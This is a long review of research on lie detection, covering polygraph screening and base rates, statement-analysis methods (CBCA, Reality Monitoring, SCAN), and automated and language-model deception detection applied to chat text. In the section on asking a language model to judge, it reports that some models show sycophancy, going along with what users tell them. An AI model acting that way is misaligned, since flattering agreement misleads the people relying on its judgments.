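When the test is set to flag very few people, passing it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the Council found that security officials widely regarded people who passed as "cleared". After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen had been spying, it tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had results that it could not resolve. The committee thought that, with a threshold that flagged so few people, three tests during Hanssen's 15 years of spying would probably have missed him.

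Some medical screening tests also flag mostly healthy people, but doctors can follow a suspicious mammogram with a biopsy. The polygraph has no comparable follow-up test. The committee therefore advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a fail only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee.

### The defenders' case

Supporters of the polygraph put its accuracy higher than the committee did, often at 90% or more. The American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, responded to the Council's report with its own survey of research, *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques*, by Gougler, Nelson and colleagues. It included only studies that met the association's standards of practice.

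Honts and colleagues deliberately included a wider range of studies. They pooled 138 datasets on the comparison-question test and found a correlation of 0.69 between guilt and the test result. Inconclusive results lower this figure, though less than errors do. If no results were inconclusive and the two error rates were equal, a test with that correlation would be right about 85% of the time on an even mix of guilty and innocent people. They found no sign of publication bias. Accuracy was higher when the people tested had more at stake, which counts against the claim that laboratory studies overstate the test's accuracy. Handler, one of the co-authors, had also served on the association's committee, which is a reason to want independent confirmation but not to dismiss the result.

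Critics object most strongly to how studies of real cases establish who was guilty. Researchers usually rely on confessions, but a suspect who fails the test is more likely to confess, partly because the examiner then presses him. The Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the polygraph and 100 pass:

- Of the 200 who fail, 30% confess, which gives the researchers 60 cases.
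- Of the 100 who pass, 10% confess, which gives them ten more.
- The researchers therefore have 70 confirmed guilty suspects, 60 of whom failed the test, and report a detection rate of 86%.

The true rate is 67%. The other 230 guilty suspects never enter the study, because nobody established their guilt.

A worthless test could look perfect. Suppose the polygraph is no better than tossing a coin, and guilty suspects confess only after failing it. Every suspect whose guilt is confirmed by a confession will then have failed, so the apparent detection rate will be 100%. The same selection can affect innocent suspects. If an examiner tests several suspects in turn and stops when one fails and confesses, the confession clears the others, all of whom had passed.

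The psychologist William Iacono published a thought experiment along these lines in 1991. Honts and colleagues complain that he and Gershon Ben-Shakhar later treated it as evidence. Honts and colleagues are right that it doesn't show how large the bias is, or that the polygraph is no better than chance. But it does show that we can't tell a good test from a bad one by a high score in confession-based studies. The laboratory studies don't have this problem, because the experimenters decide who is guilty, and these studies are the best evidence that the test works at all.

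Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019). They concluded that its quality had changed little since 2003 and that the Council's findings still stood, including that the test's error rate is unknown. Another review, *Lie Detection*, finds that physiological methods perform better than judgements of nonverbal behaviour but fall well short of the standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt".

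This dispute matters less for screening than it seems. If the test correctly classified 90% of spies and 90% of innocent employees, as its supporters claim, it would catch nine of the ten spies in the committee's example but also fail 999 innocent people. More than 99% of those who failed would be innocent.

Supporters also argue that the polygraph is useful even when inaccurate, because it deters spies from applying for jobs and prompts people to admit wrongdoing. The committee thought this was probably true to some extent, and officials in several agencies told it that the polygraph uncovered more disqualifying conduct than background checks did. But these benefits come from people's belief in the machine. The committee found no evidence that people confess more readily when connected to a working polygraph than when connected to an inert box they think is one. An agency that wants the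 deterrent can set the threshold so that hardly anyone fails, as several seemed to do, but then it can't rely on the test to find spies.

### Employment law and the courts

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie-detector test. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) lists the exceptions. An employer investigating a theft or other loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects them. The employee may refuse, or stop the test at any time. Some security firms and drug companies may also test job applicants.

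The exception for thefts fits the evidence fairly well, since it requires a specific incident and a reason for suspicion. But the Act doesn't cover federal, state or local government, so agencies can still screen for spies, where the base rate is lowest. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories the committee had studied, voluntarily stopped testing applicants and employees without specific cause in October 2006, four years after the committee's findings (Cumming, 2007, *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

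Courts have mostly been sceptical. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the US Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded all polygraph evidence, because scientists disagreed substantially about whether the test was valid. Judges also worry that an expert who says a witness lied is doing the jury's job. Other federal courts can admit the results at the trial judge's discretion. As of 2021, according to Honts and colleagues, about half the states admitted them if both sides had agreed, and New Mexico admitted them without agreement. Poland and Belgium also admit them.

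### Lessons for other screening tests

Anyone who builds a screening test should validate it on the people it will screen. Medical researchers learned this from tests that did well in early trials on patients who were clearly ill or clearly healthy, then did worse in ordinary practice. In polygraph studies, usually about half of the people tested were guilty, and almost always more than a fifth were. The agencies that screened their own staff could have gathered more relevant evidence, but they didn't collect data in a form that would show how often the test was right. Such evidence would have to include the truth about people who passed, because any spies the test missed are among them.

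The developer should also report the errors at the threshold in use. Both columns of the committee's table describe the same test, with an index of 0.90, but about 40 times as many people fail at one threshold as at the other. A user also cannot assume that a familiar threshold will perform the same way elsewhere. Among laboratory studies in which about 10% of innocent people failed, the share of guilty people who failed ranged from 43% to 100%.

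A test that works in investigations may be useless for screening. The committee considered a test with an index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars. If half of a group of criminal suspects are guilty, a suspect who fails the test has an 81% chance of being deceptive. In a workforce with one liar per 1,000 people, that chance is 0.4%. The same arithmetic applies to a company that screens chat users for the few who intend harm.

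## Statement analysis: judging truth from the words alone

Some investigators try to judge whether a statement is true from the words alone, using a transcript or a written account. A company reviewing a chat also has only the text. The best-known methods are Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA), which courts in several countries accept for children's testimony; Reality Monitoring, which grew out of memory research; and Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN), which police forces around the world use. In each method, a person checks the statement for a list of features, though later researchers have had computers score the text.

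### Statement Validity Assessment

In many cases of alleged child sexual abuse, a court has only the child's word against the accused's. The German psychologist Udo Undeutsch argued that accounts of real experiences differ in content and quality from invented ones. Psychologists who assessed witnesses listed the differences they had noticed, and in 1989 Max Steller and Günter Köhnken combined these lists into the 19 criteria of Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA). Amado, Arce and Fariña (2015) point out in *Undeutsch hypothesis and Criteria Based Content Analysis* that the criteria therefore came from experience with cases.

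CBCA is one part of a longer procedure called Statement Validity Assessment:

1. An interviewer asks the child to describe what happened in her own words, with as little prompting as possible, and records the answer.
2. A rater reads the transcript and marks which of the 19 criteria it meets, or how strongly it meets them. This step is CBCA.
3. The evaluator uses a "validity checklist" to consider what else could explain the quality of the statement, such as the child's age and verbal ability, the interviewer's technique or the time since the event.
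4. The evaluator weighs all this and decides whether the child probably experienced what she described. No formula combines the criteria.

Some criteria are features that are supposedly hard to invent, such as remembered conversation, unexpected complications, or details that the child describes accurately but doesn't understand. Others are things a liar would supposedly leave out for fear of looking dishonest. A truthful child may correct herself, admit that she has forgotten something, or make excuses for the person who hurt her.

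According to *Validity of Content-Based Techniques to Distinguish True and Fabricated Statements* (Oberlader, Naefgen and colleagues, 2016), an account that meets the criteria is more likely to come from experience, but failing to meet them doesn't imply that the speaker made it up.

### Reality Monitoring

In 1981, the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye described how people tell memories of real events from memories of imagined ones. Memories of real events should contain more sensory information and more context, such as where things were and the order of events, while memories of imagined events should contain more reasoning. The review *Verbal Lie Detection* gives the example of someone who concludes that he must have been wearing a coat because the night was cold.

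Researchers turned this into a lie-detection method by assuming that a liar is describing something imagined. A rater scores the statement for sensory and contextual detail, and in some versions counts reasoning against it. There is no standard list of criteria. Oberlader and colleagues mention one version with eight and another with only four: visual, auditory, spatial and temporal details. Raters tend to agree with each other more often than when they use CBCA, perhaps because it is easier to recognise a sound or a place than to decide what counts as an account of someone's mental state.

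### Scientific Content Analysis

SCAN's inventor, Avinoam Sapir, is a former Israeli polygraph examiner whose work led him to believe that liars and truthful people use language differently. Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues (2016) describe the procedure in *Scientific Content Analysis (SCAN) Cannot Distinguish Between Truthful and Fabricated Accounts*. The investigator asks a suspect, witness or alleged victim to write down everything that happened during a certain period, and doesn't interrupt. A trained analyst then marks up a copy with colours, circles and underlining, and uses the marks to plan further questions or to judge whether the statement is true.

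The supposed signs of deception include:

- missing pronouns, especially a missing "I"
- an unexplained change in wording, such as a "car" that becomes a "vehicle"
- people whom the writer doesn't introduce by name and role, as in "We stole the key"
- corrections and admitted gaps in memory
- an account whose proportions differ from 20% before the main event, 50% on the event and 30% after it.

Sapir gave no theoretical reason why these features should distinguish lies from truths.

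### One message, three readings

Suppose a user who wants to get into an email account writes this to an assistant:

> It's my own account. My sister set it up in our kitchen in March, no, April, because the boiler had just broken. She told me to write the password down and I didn't, stupidly. I can't remember which email we used for the login.

| Words | Suggests truth | Suggests invention |
|---|---|---|
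| "in our kitchen", "April" | Context (CBCA, Reality Monitoring) | |
| "March, no, April" | Spontaneous correction (CBCA) | Spontaneous correction (SCAN) |
| "because the boiler had just broken" | Link to an outside event (CBCA) | Reasoning (Reality Monitoring) |
| "I didn't, stupidly" | Self-criticism (CBCA) | |
| "Can't remember which email" | Admitted gap in memory (CBCA) | Admitted gap and missing "I" (SCAN) |
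| "account", later "login" | | Change in wording (SCAN) |

The owner could write all this because it happened. A thief could take the sister, the kitchen and the boiler from his own life and change only whose account it was. The thief also wouldn't name the recovery email, because he never knew it. The correction is weak evidence in a typed message, because anyone who notices the mistake can delete it before sending. Many people routinely leave out "I" in chats.

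### What CBCA and Reality Monitoring achieved

Vrij (2005), in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis*, reviewed the first 37 studies of CBCA. According to Oberlader and colleagues' summary of his findings, true statements had higher total scores than lies in 11 of 12 studies, and the error rate in laboratory studies was about 30%.

Oberlader and colleagues later pooled 56 studies of CBCA and Reality Monitoring. Scores for true and invented statements differed by 1.03 standard deviations, ten times the difference for a typical cue to lying. An evaluator using a tool this accurate could recognise 70% of true statements while wrongly accepting 30% of invented ones. The two methods didn't differ significantly.

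This is better than the 54% that people achieve unaided. But if ten of 1,000 statements were invented, the evaluator would doubt about 300 true ones while catching seven of the invented ones.

The true difference may be smaller. Oberlader and colleagues used a standard method to estimate how many unfavourable studies were missing. One version of the calculation found none, but another found 14 and reduced the difference to 0.58, which corresponds to about 61% accuracy on an even mix of true and false statements. They returned to the problem with 71 studies after simulations showed that the usual ways of pooling studies can find an effect where none exists if the data are biased. In her dissertation, *Meta-Analyses on the Validity of Verbal Tools for Credibility Assessment* (2019), Oberlader reports that different corrections gave answers from no effect to a large one. In *Validity of content-based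 techniques for credibility assessment* (2021), Oberlader, Quinten and colleagues relied on the only correction that had performed well in their own tests, and it indicated a moderate to large effect. CBCA and Reality Monitoring therefore probably work to some extent, but it is hard to say how well.

These studies also differ from court practice, where an expert judges whether a particular statement is true. Only six of the 56 studies tested such judgments. Another 22 fitted a formula to statements that the researchers already knew to be true or false, and only three of those corrected for the inflated accuracy this produces. The rest compared average scores.

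Amado and colleagues examined the criteria one by one, first in 20 publications on children and then, in *Criteria-Based Content Analysis (CBCA) reality criteria in adults* (2016), in 39 studies of adults. The table gives the differences between true and invented statements in standard deviations. Amado and colleagues also report higher figures that correct for disagreement between raters, but a court has to rely on raters who sometimes disagree.

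| Criterion | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Logical structure | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Unstructured telling | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Quantity of details | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Context of time and place | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Descriptions of interactions | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reproduced conversation | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Unexpected complications | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Unusual details | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Superfluous details | 0.42 | 0.14 |
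| Details described but misunderstood | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Links to outside events | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Speaker's own mental state | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Perpetrator's mental state | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Spontaneous corrections | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Admitting lack of memory | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Doubting one's own testimony | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Self-criticism | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Pardoning the perpetrator | 0.23 | −0.02 |
| Details typical of the offence | 1.25 | 0.28 |
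| **Total score** | **0.78** | **0.55** |

Quantity of details was the most consistent criterion for distinguishing true from false accounts in both children and adults. The high figure for details typical of the offence comes from only five studies of children, and the difference is much smaller in adults. The criteria based on what liars supposedly avoid saying were less effective, and two of them, self-criticism and pardoning the perpetrator, did not distinguish true from false accounts in adults. Results for even the successful criteria varied so much between studies that Amado and colleagues advise against using them indiscriminately.

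Their results for children look much better in real cases, with an error rate of about 10% compared with 36.5% in experiments. One possible reason is that a false accusation of abuse is harder to invent than a story for a psychologist. But researchers often relied on confessions and court judgments to decide which real accusations were true, and both can depend on the quality of the child's statement. A detailed statement strengthens the case, which makes a guilty man more likely to confess. The psychologist's assessment of the statement can also influence the verdict. In an analysis of Spanish judgments that Amado and colleagues cite, courts convicted in 93.3% of cases where the psychologist's report supported the statement, and acquitted in all the cases where it didn't. Researchers who use such verdicts to test the method are partly testing it against its own results, much as confessions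 after a failed polygraph test make the polygraph look accurate.

### The tests of SCAN

Two early studies of real police statements seemed to support SCAN. In one, analysts classified 84% of 30 statements correctly. In the other, SCAN-trained officers were right about 78% of the time, but experienced officers who didn't use SCAN did about as well. Bogaard and colleagues object that neither study had hard evidence of which statements were true. If an analyst wrongly believed a suspect, the police might stop investigating, and nobody would discover the mistake.

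Controlled studies have been much less favourable. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2012), in *Does the truth come out in the writing?*, asked 61 people to write about what they had just been doing. Some told the truth, some told an outright lie, and some concealed part of what they had done. SCAN did not distinguish the truthful accounts from either kind of lie, but Reality Monitoring did.

*SCAN as an investigative tool* (Vanderhallen, Jaspaert and Vervaeke, 2016) compared SCAN-trained police officers with other officers and students. According to Bogaard and colleagues, the trained officers were right 68% of the time, the other officers 72% and the students 65%. These results are no evidence that SCAN helped. Each person judged only four statements, though, so the results don't establish how accurate any group would be elsewhere. In a second study, Vanderhallen and her colleagues found that raters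 seldom agreed on which SCAN criteria a statement met.

Bogaard and colleagues had 117 students each write one true and one invented account of a recent bad experience. Raters who didn't know which was which scored the 234 accounts on a set of criteria. The average totals were almost the same, 5.33 for true accounts and 5.15 for invented ones. A formula fitted to the criteria correctly classified 59% of the true accounts and 65% of the invented ones, but only 53% and 50% when tested on accounts not used to fit it.

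Only a change in wording distinguished the invented accounts from the true ones. It appeared in 29 of the invented accounts and 14 of the true ones, a likelihood ratio of only about 2.

Corrections appeared in 58% of the invented accounts and 56% of the true ones, and admitted memory gaps appeared in 16% of the invented accounts and 19% of the true ones. Bogaard and colleagues argue that where CBCA and SCAN interpret these features in opposite ways, CBCA is more likely to be right because it has more research behind it. That is reasonable, but in their own data neither feature did much to distinguish true accounts from invented ones, whichever way it was interpreted.

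Supporters of SCAN could reply that police use it differently, since Bogaard and colleagues imposed a scoring system that SCAN itself lacks. Their experiment also doesn't test whether SCAN helps investigators think of good questions. But Bogaard and colleagues point out that SCAN is supposed to detect differences between true and false statements in general, so the differences should have appeared here too. CBCA and Reality Monitoring scores did differ between true and false statements in a subset of these accounts. Agencies around the world still train staff to use SCAN, according to *SCANning for truth* (Goormans, Mergaerts and Vandeviver, 2024).

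### Why the same score can mean different things

CBCA has no agreed score at which a statement counts as true. Practitioners have suggested requiring three criteria, or seven including the first five, but Amado and colleagues found no rigorous evidence for either rule. In one study of partner violence, some invented statements met as many as 13 criteria. Rejecting every invented statement in that study would have meant requiring 14 criteria, which only 36% of the true statements met.

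Raters also have to decide what counts as meeting a criterion. One manual defines a description of an interaction as a chain of actions and reactions, but Oberlader and colleagues ask how many actions and reactions make a chain. In the adult studies, the average reliability of a single criterion was .61, where 1 is perfect. Amado and colleagues estimate the reliability of the total score at .97, but they calculated this as if the criteria were repeated measurements of the same thing, which is doubtful for a list that includes both logical structure and forgiving the perpetrator.

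Scores also depend on the speaker. In one experiment, 14- and 15-year-olds scored highest and 5- and 6-year-olds lowest. People with better verbal and social skills can also tell a better story, whether or not it is true. In some studies, familiarity with an event affected scores more than whether the account was true. For example, a child who has often been to hospital may invent a more convincing account of a visit than another child can give of a real one. *The Strategic Meaning of CBCA Criteria From the Perspective of Deceivers* mentions children who scored higher when inventing than when telling the truth.

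Evaluators are supposed to allow for this by asking whether the statement is better than this person could have invented. But Oberlader and colleagues note that no norms exist for what to expect from someone of a given ability. Evaluators must also learn about the case, including any motive to lie. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* reports that researchers know little about how such information affects evaluators' ratings.

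A truthful account may also be short, because the event was simple or the speaker doesn't want to talk about it. For most people who can't get into their email, "I forgot my password" is a complete and accurate explanation, but it would meet hardly any of the criteria. Someone who sincerely remembers an event that never happened may give a detailed account. Oberlader and colleagues excluded false memories from their analysis because neither CBCA nor Reality Monitoring can distinguish them from true ones.

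People who know the criteria can make their statements look more credible. Children and young adults who had learned the CBCA criteria scored higher than those who hadn't, although some features were hard to fake even with instruction. When Oberlader and colleagues grouped their studies, only the group with trained participants had results compatible with no difference between truths and lies. Amado and colleagues found three studies that compared coached liars with truthful adults. The coached liars scored higher in one and lower in two, but all three studies were too small to settle the question.

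### Standing in court

Courts in Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and some US states have accepted these assessments, while British and Canadian courts have not. In Germany, CBCA is common practice under a ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, according to *Proposing immersive virtual reality scenarios for validating verbal content analysis methods*. The court set minimum requirements for experts in that 1999 ruling. They must assume that the statement is untrue until that assumption no longer fits the evidence. They must also test specific alternatives, such as suggestion by an adult or a motive to accuse falsely, and explain their reasoning so that others can check it.

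Starting from this assumption protects the accused. If the expert can't rule out invention, the court has a reason for doubt, but it hasn't established that the child lied. If a company applied the same rule to its users' explanations, the rule would instead harm the people under suspicion when they couldn't write a convincing account of themselves.

The best argument for accepting the method is that the court has to decide whom to believe anyway, and judges who rely on their own impressions are likely to do worse. Germany's Federal Court had rejected polygraph evidence a year earlier, so it didn't favor lie detection in general. Amado and colleagues also argue that CBCA meets most of the standards the US Supreme Court set for scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), since researchers have tested it, published the results and estimated its error rate. They leave open whether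 scientists generally accept it. The psychologist Charles Honts thought they did, but Vrij noted that nobody had asked scientists for their views.

Knowing the error rate doesn't make it acceptable. In their review of adult studies, Amado and colleagues say a criminal court should never accept an invented accusation as true, yet even under the best conditions they found, more than one in five invented accounts could pass as true. They conclude that CBCA alone is a poor tool for assessing claims of partner violence. Vrij thinks Statement Validity Assessment is not accurate enough for use as expert scientific evidence in criminal courts. He suggests it might still be useful to the police, who can look for more evidence when a statement seems doubtful.

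## Automated lie detection from text

CBCA, Reality Monitoring and SCAN require a trained person to read every statement, and raters sometimes disagree. A program can score millions of messages by the same rule. Researchers have been building such programs for more than two decades, and their results suggest how much a company could learn about honesty from chat text alone.

### From word counts to language models

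The basic procedure has stayed much the same:

1. Researchers collect statements and label each one true or false. They often get the labels by asking some people to lie and others to be honest.
2. They turn each statement into numbers.
3. A program searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the numbers.
4. The researchers test the rule on statements that the program didn't see in step 3.

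Most of the technical progress has been in steps 2 and 3. Early programs counted words from lists that psychologists had compiled. The best known, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), calculates what percentage of a text's words fall into each of more than 100 categories, such as first-person pronouns. Matthew Newman and colleagues used word categories to study lies in 2003. One theory behind this approach is that liars distance themselves from their stories, and so write "I" and "me" less often.

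A "bag of words" program counts every word and ignores the order, so it needs no theory about which words to count. Later programs use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that words with similar meanings get similar numbers. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on a few thousand labelled truths and lies, or ask the model whether a statement is a lie without this extra training.

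For step 4, most researchers use cross-validation. They might split the statements into ten parts, train the program on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until they have tested it on every part. The average of the ten scores is the program's accuracy. This prevents memorised examples from inflating the score, as they did with many older formulas. But all ten parts come from the same collection of statements.

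Individual word cues are weak signs of lying. Hauch and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of computer-coded cues and found that lies and truths differed by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) convert that to 55% accuracy on an even mix of lies and truths, about the same as an unaided human judge.

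Programs that combine cues do better. Loconte and colleagues pooled results for 3,653 programs from 25 years of research and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4% when half the statements are lies. If such a program is equally accurate on lies and truths, its "lie" verdict has a likelihood ratio of about 3, compared with 1.2 for the average person. That verdict would raise a 1% probability that a statement is a lie to about 3%.

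The same review compares the 74.4% with the roughly 70% human raters achieve using CBCA and Reality Monitoring, and suggests that verbal lie detection has a ceiling of 70–75%. More advanced programs have barely improved accuracy. Fine-tuned language models such as BERT were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models. Larger models, which researchers mostly prompted without fine-tuning, were 1.2 points less accurate.

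We would expect a shared ceiling if lying leaves only faint traces in words, but it could also arise because researchers often reuse a few collections of statements. The review provides little evidence about current models, since its literature search ended in March 2025 and only 12 of the pooled reports tested large language models.

### Why accuracy drops on new text

In 2011, Myle Ott and colleagues trained programs to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, with close to 90% accuracy. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, while workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were paid to write the fakes. The fake and genuine reviews therefore differed in who wrote them, where and why, as well as in honesty. A program could score well by learning how paid workers write, and it might then miss a fake review by the hotel's owner. Loconte and colleagues warn that these differences may have inflated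 accuracy. They examined 289 reports, 74 of which used these hotel reviews.

Accuracy can fall in a new sample even when the topic stays the same. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues (2018) asked people to write true or false statements about their weekend plans. Their program correctly classified more than 80% of the first sample, but only 63% of a second, independent sample.

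Accuracy may fall almost to chance when the topic changes too. Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned FLAN-T5, an open model from Google, on three collections: 2,500 opinions on subjects such as abortion, 5,506 accounts of personal memories and 1,640 statements about future plans. The table compares the accuracy of the larger of the two versions they tried with that of a simple bag-of-words program.

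| Statements tested | Bag of words, trained on the same collection | FLAN-T5, trained on the same collection | FLAN-T5, trained on the other two collections | FLAN-T5, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 76% | 83% | 49% | 83% |
| Memories | 58% | 81% | 54% | 80% |
| Plans | 67% | 72% | 56% | 72% |

A model trained on opinions could tell whether an opinion was truthful or a lie about 83% of the time, but it did no better than chance on opinions when trained on memories and plans instead. Its 56% accuracy on plans was only slightly better than the 52% it would have scored by calling every one of those statements a lie.

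This may be because some differences between true and false statements reversed from one kind of statement to another, so a rule learned from one kind can give the wrong answer on another. True opinions were longer than false ones (67 words on average, compared with 51), and so were true memories (270 and 241), but false plans were longer than true ones (54 and 47). Concrete words were more common in lies when people gave opinions, but more common in truths when they described plans. Liars referred to themselves less than honest people did in their opinions, as the distancing theory predicts, but more in their memories and plans.

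Training on all three collections restored the accuracy, so supporters of these methods can reasonably reply that the programs need broader data. In the 2026 review, Loconte and colleagues propose training one large model on all the available collections, hoping it will learn signs of lying that hold across topics and languages. That may work, but the last column of the table isn't evidence that it will. The model in that column had already been trained on labelled examples of every kind of statement in the test, so we don't know how it would do on a fourth kind.

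The review found a much smaller average loss, 4.7 percentage points, when researchers tested programs on a separate dataset. Some of those datasets presumably closely resembled the training data, whereas FLAN-T5 was trained on memories and tested on opinions. The 4.7 figure is also rough, since the same statistical analysis predicts an accuracy of 13%, far below chance, for datasets with the least reliable labels. Loconte and colleagues advise caution about that estimate, because nearly all those datasets came from one type of source and the analysis couldn't separate the effect of the source from that of the labels. Only about a quarter of the programs in the review had been tested on a separate dataset.

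Improving the training data would also require better labels. Only 36 of the 289 reports used tasks in which the researchers could fully check what people said, such as describing an object or a video. Another 75 inferred who was lying, for example from court decisions or raters' opinions. A program trained on raters' opinions learns what people find suspicious, which is a poor guide to lying. Misuse classifiers trained on human labels can have the same problem.

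Most of the research reports (64%) studied invented stories. Outside the laboratory, a liar often tells a mostly true story and changes one detail. A thief, for example, might include real details about his own kitchen and boiler in a false account. A program then has very few false words to analyze.

### Asking a language model to judge

An assistant that doubts a user's story is usually a general-purpose model with no special training in lie detection. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) tested how well such a model can tell whether people are lying. Their 12 studies used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older and fairly small Google model, and varied the type and length of the communication, the share of lies and the persona given to the model. The model's best accuracy was only 57.7%, on truths and lies about people's feelings towards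 their friends.

Tekip's *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can* reports that the model tended to label statements about friends as true and statements from interrogations as lies. Michigan State University (2025) reports that the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths.

The model accused 85.8% of liars and 80.5% of honest people. Its likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.07, which makes an accusation almost worthless as evidence. The model's accuracy would still look high on a test made mostly of lies. The table applies these two rates to tests with different shares of lies and compares the results with those of the average human judge from Bond and DePaulo's analysis and a program that always answers "lie".

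| Share of lies in the test | Model's accuracy | Average human's accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "lie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 53% | 54% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 60% | 10% |
| 1% | 20% | 61% | 1% |

The model seems to beat people by 30 points on the test with 90% lies, but it does slightly worse than they do on an even mix of lies and true statements. If ten of 1,000 statements were lies, it would label about 806 statements as lies, including nine of the ten real ones.

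Other models err toward believing what they are told. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on truths and poorly on lies. The paper calls this sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what people tell it. Such a model would score very well on a test made mostly of truths because of this bias. A company that switched models could go from accusing most of its honest users to believing most of its liars, without getting any better at telling them apart. Anyone testing a model's lie detection should therefore report its accuracy on lies and on truths separately.

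These models all date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, perhaps by detecting contradictions that weaker models miss, but greater ability helps only if liars and honest people write different things.

### When people can overrule the program

Human review, which companies usually present as protection against a program's mistakes, did not improve automated lie detection in Kleinberg and Verschuere's *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021). Their program correctly judged 69% of 1,640 statements about people's plans. Human judges then saw its verdicts. Accuracy fell to chance among judges who could overrule the verdicts completely, and it did not improve among those who could only adjust them within limits. Kleinberg and Verschuere suggest that truth bias may explain this.

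*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with a similar result. The researchers gave 373 people statements about operations, car accidents and missed deadlines, each with a verdict supposedly from a lie-detection algorithm. They had made up the verdicts so that 89% were right for some participants and 54% for others. The more accurate verdicts had an AUC of 0.90, but the people who saw them scored only 0.76. In the other group, people scored 0.57 and the verdicts 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

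People mostly resisted accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved the better algorithm's "lie" verdicts about 17 points towards "true", but its "true" verdicts only about 3 points towards "lie". They also moved accusations further when the algorithm seemed more confident. The scale could explain some of this, since a verdict near one end has room to move only towards the other. But people didn't move confident "true" verdicts further, so the scale can't be the whole explanation. Distrusting confident accusations did no extra harm here, because the researchers assigned the confidence levels at random, so a confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one.

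Neither experiment shows that companies should stop staff from overruling a program. About half the statements were lies, so people lost accuracy when they dismissed the program's accusations. Where lies are rare, most accusations are false even when the program is good, and a reviewer would be right to reject most of them.

People may also rely more on a program if they see its predictions first. *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used videos from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two contestants each choose to split or steal a prize. If one steals and the other splits, the one who steals takes everything. Nearly all contestants say they will split, but 46% steal. Participants watched 20 videos and guessed what a contestant in each would do. For some participants, the researchers flagged four videos in which an algorithm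 rated the contestant very likely to steal or very likely to split. Three of the four flags were right.

When the flag came before the video, it had a large effect on people's guesses and made them more accurate. When it came after, the effect was much weaker and the gain in accuracy wasn't significant. This may help explain the earlier result, because Kleinberg and Verschuere showed people the program's verdict after they had read the statement.

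A reviewer who opens a conversation because a classifier flagged it sees the flag before she judges the conversation. Relying on the flag will help her if most flags are right, as they were in this experiment, but it will hurt honest users if most are wrong. Lie detectors can also change how willing people are to accuse someone.

### One good cue

The best evidence that people can do better than this without a program comes from experiments by Verschuere and colleagues in which judges considered only how detailed a statement was. In two of the experiments, judges read 64 handwritten alibis in which students described their past 15 minutes on campus. The liars had just staged the theft of an exam. Ratings of detail classified 65–67% of the alibis correctly, compared with 50–52% for ratings of honesty. The researchers averaged several people's ratings for each alibi and tested their cut-off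 with new judges but on the same 64 alibis, so a single judge reading a new statement might do worse.

In another experiment, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face and followed a rule of believing anyone who scored at least six out of ten for detail. The interviewers correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars. Considering extra cues made judges less accurate. In the largest comparison, judges who considered only detail were right 66% of the time, while those who also considered emotion, unexpected complications and admitted gaps in memory were right 59% of the time.

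These results show that ordinary people can use a good cue if someone tells them which one. The rule takes about a minute per statement, and a person who fails it can at least find out why. In such a setting, the rule is more useful than a general-purpose language model that is right 53% or 58% of the time.

These results depended heavily on the setting, though. All the students in the alibi experiments were accounting for the same 15 minutes on the same campus. In another experiment, everyone claimed to have gone to a bus stop to look for a woman called Michelle. A judge who reads several accounts of the same errand soon learns how much detail an honest person can give. The truth-tellers also had a recent memory to draw on and were willing to describe it. The liars lied because the researchers had told them to. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that other cues may work better in other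 settings.

A company reading a stranger's message has no comparable account to judge it against. One user explains a lost password in six words and another in 200, and the difference may reflect typing speed, command of English or patience. This variation makes the amount of detail a weaker cue, even if honest people still give more on average. In the bus-stop accounts, trained coders counted 38 details in the average true account and 26 in the average false one, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations, which allows about 68% accuracy. If the 12-detail gap were the same among chat users but the amount of detail varied twice as much from person to person, the difference would shrink to 0.48 standard deviations and the best possible accuracy to about 59%.

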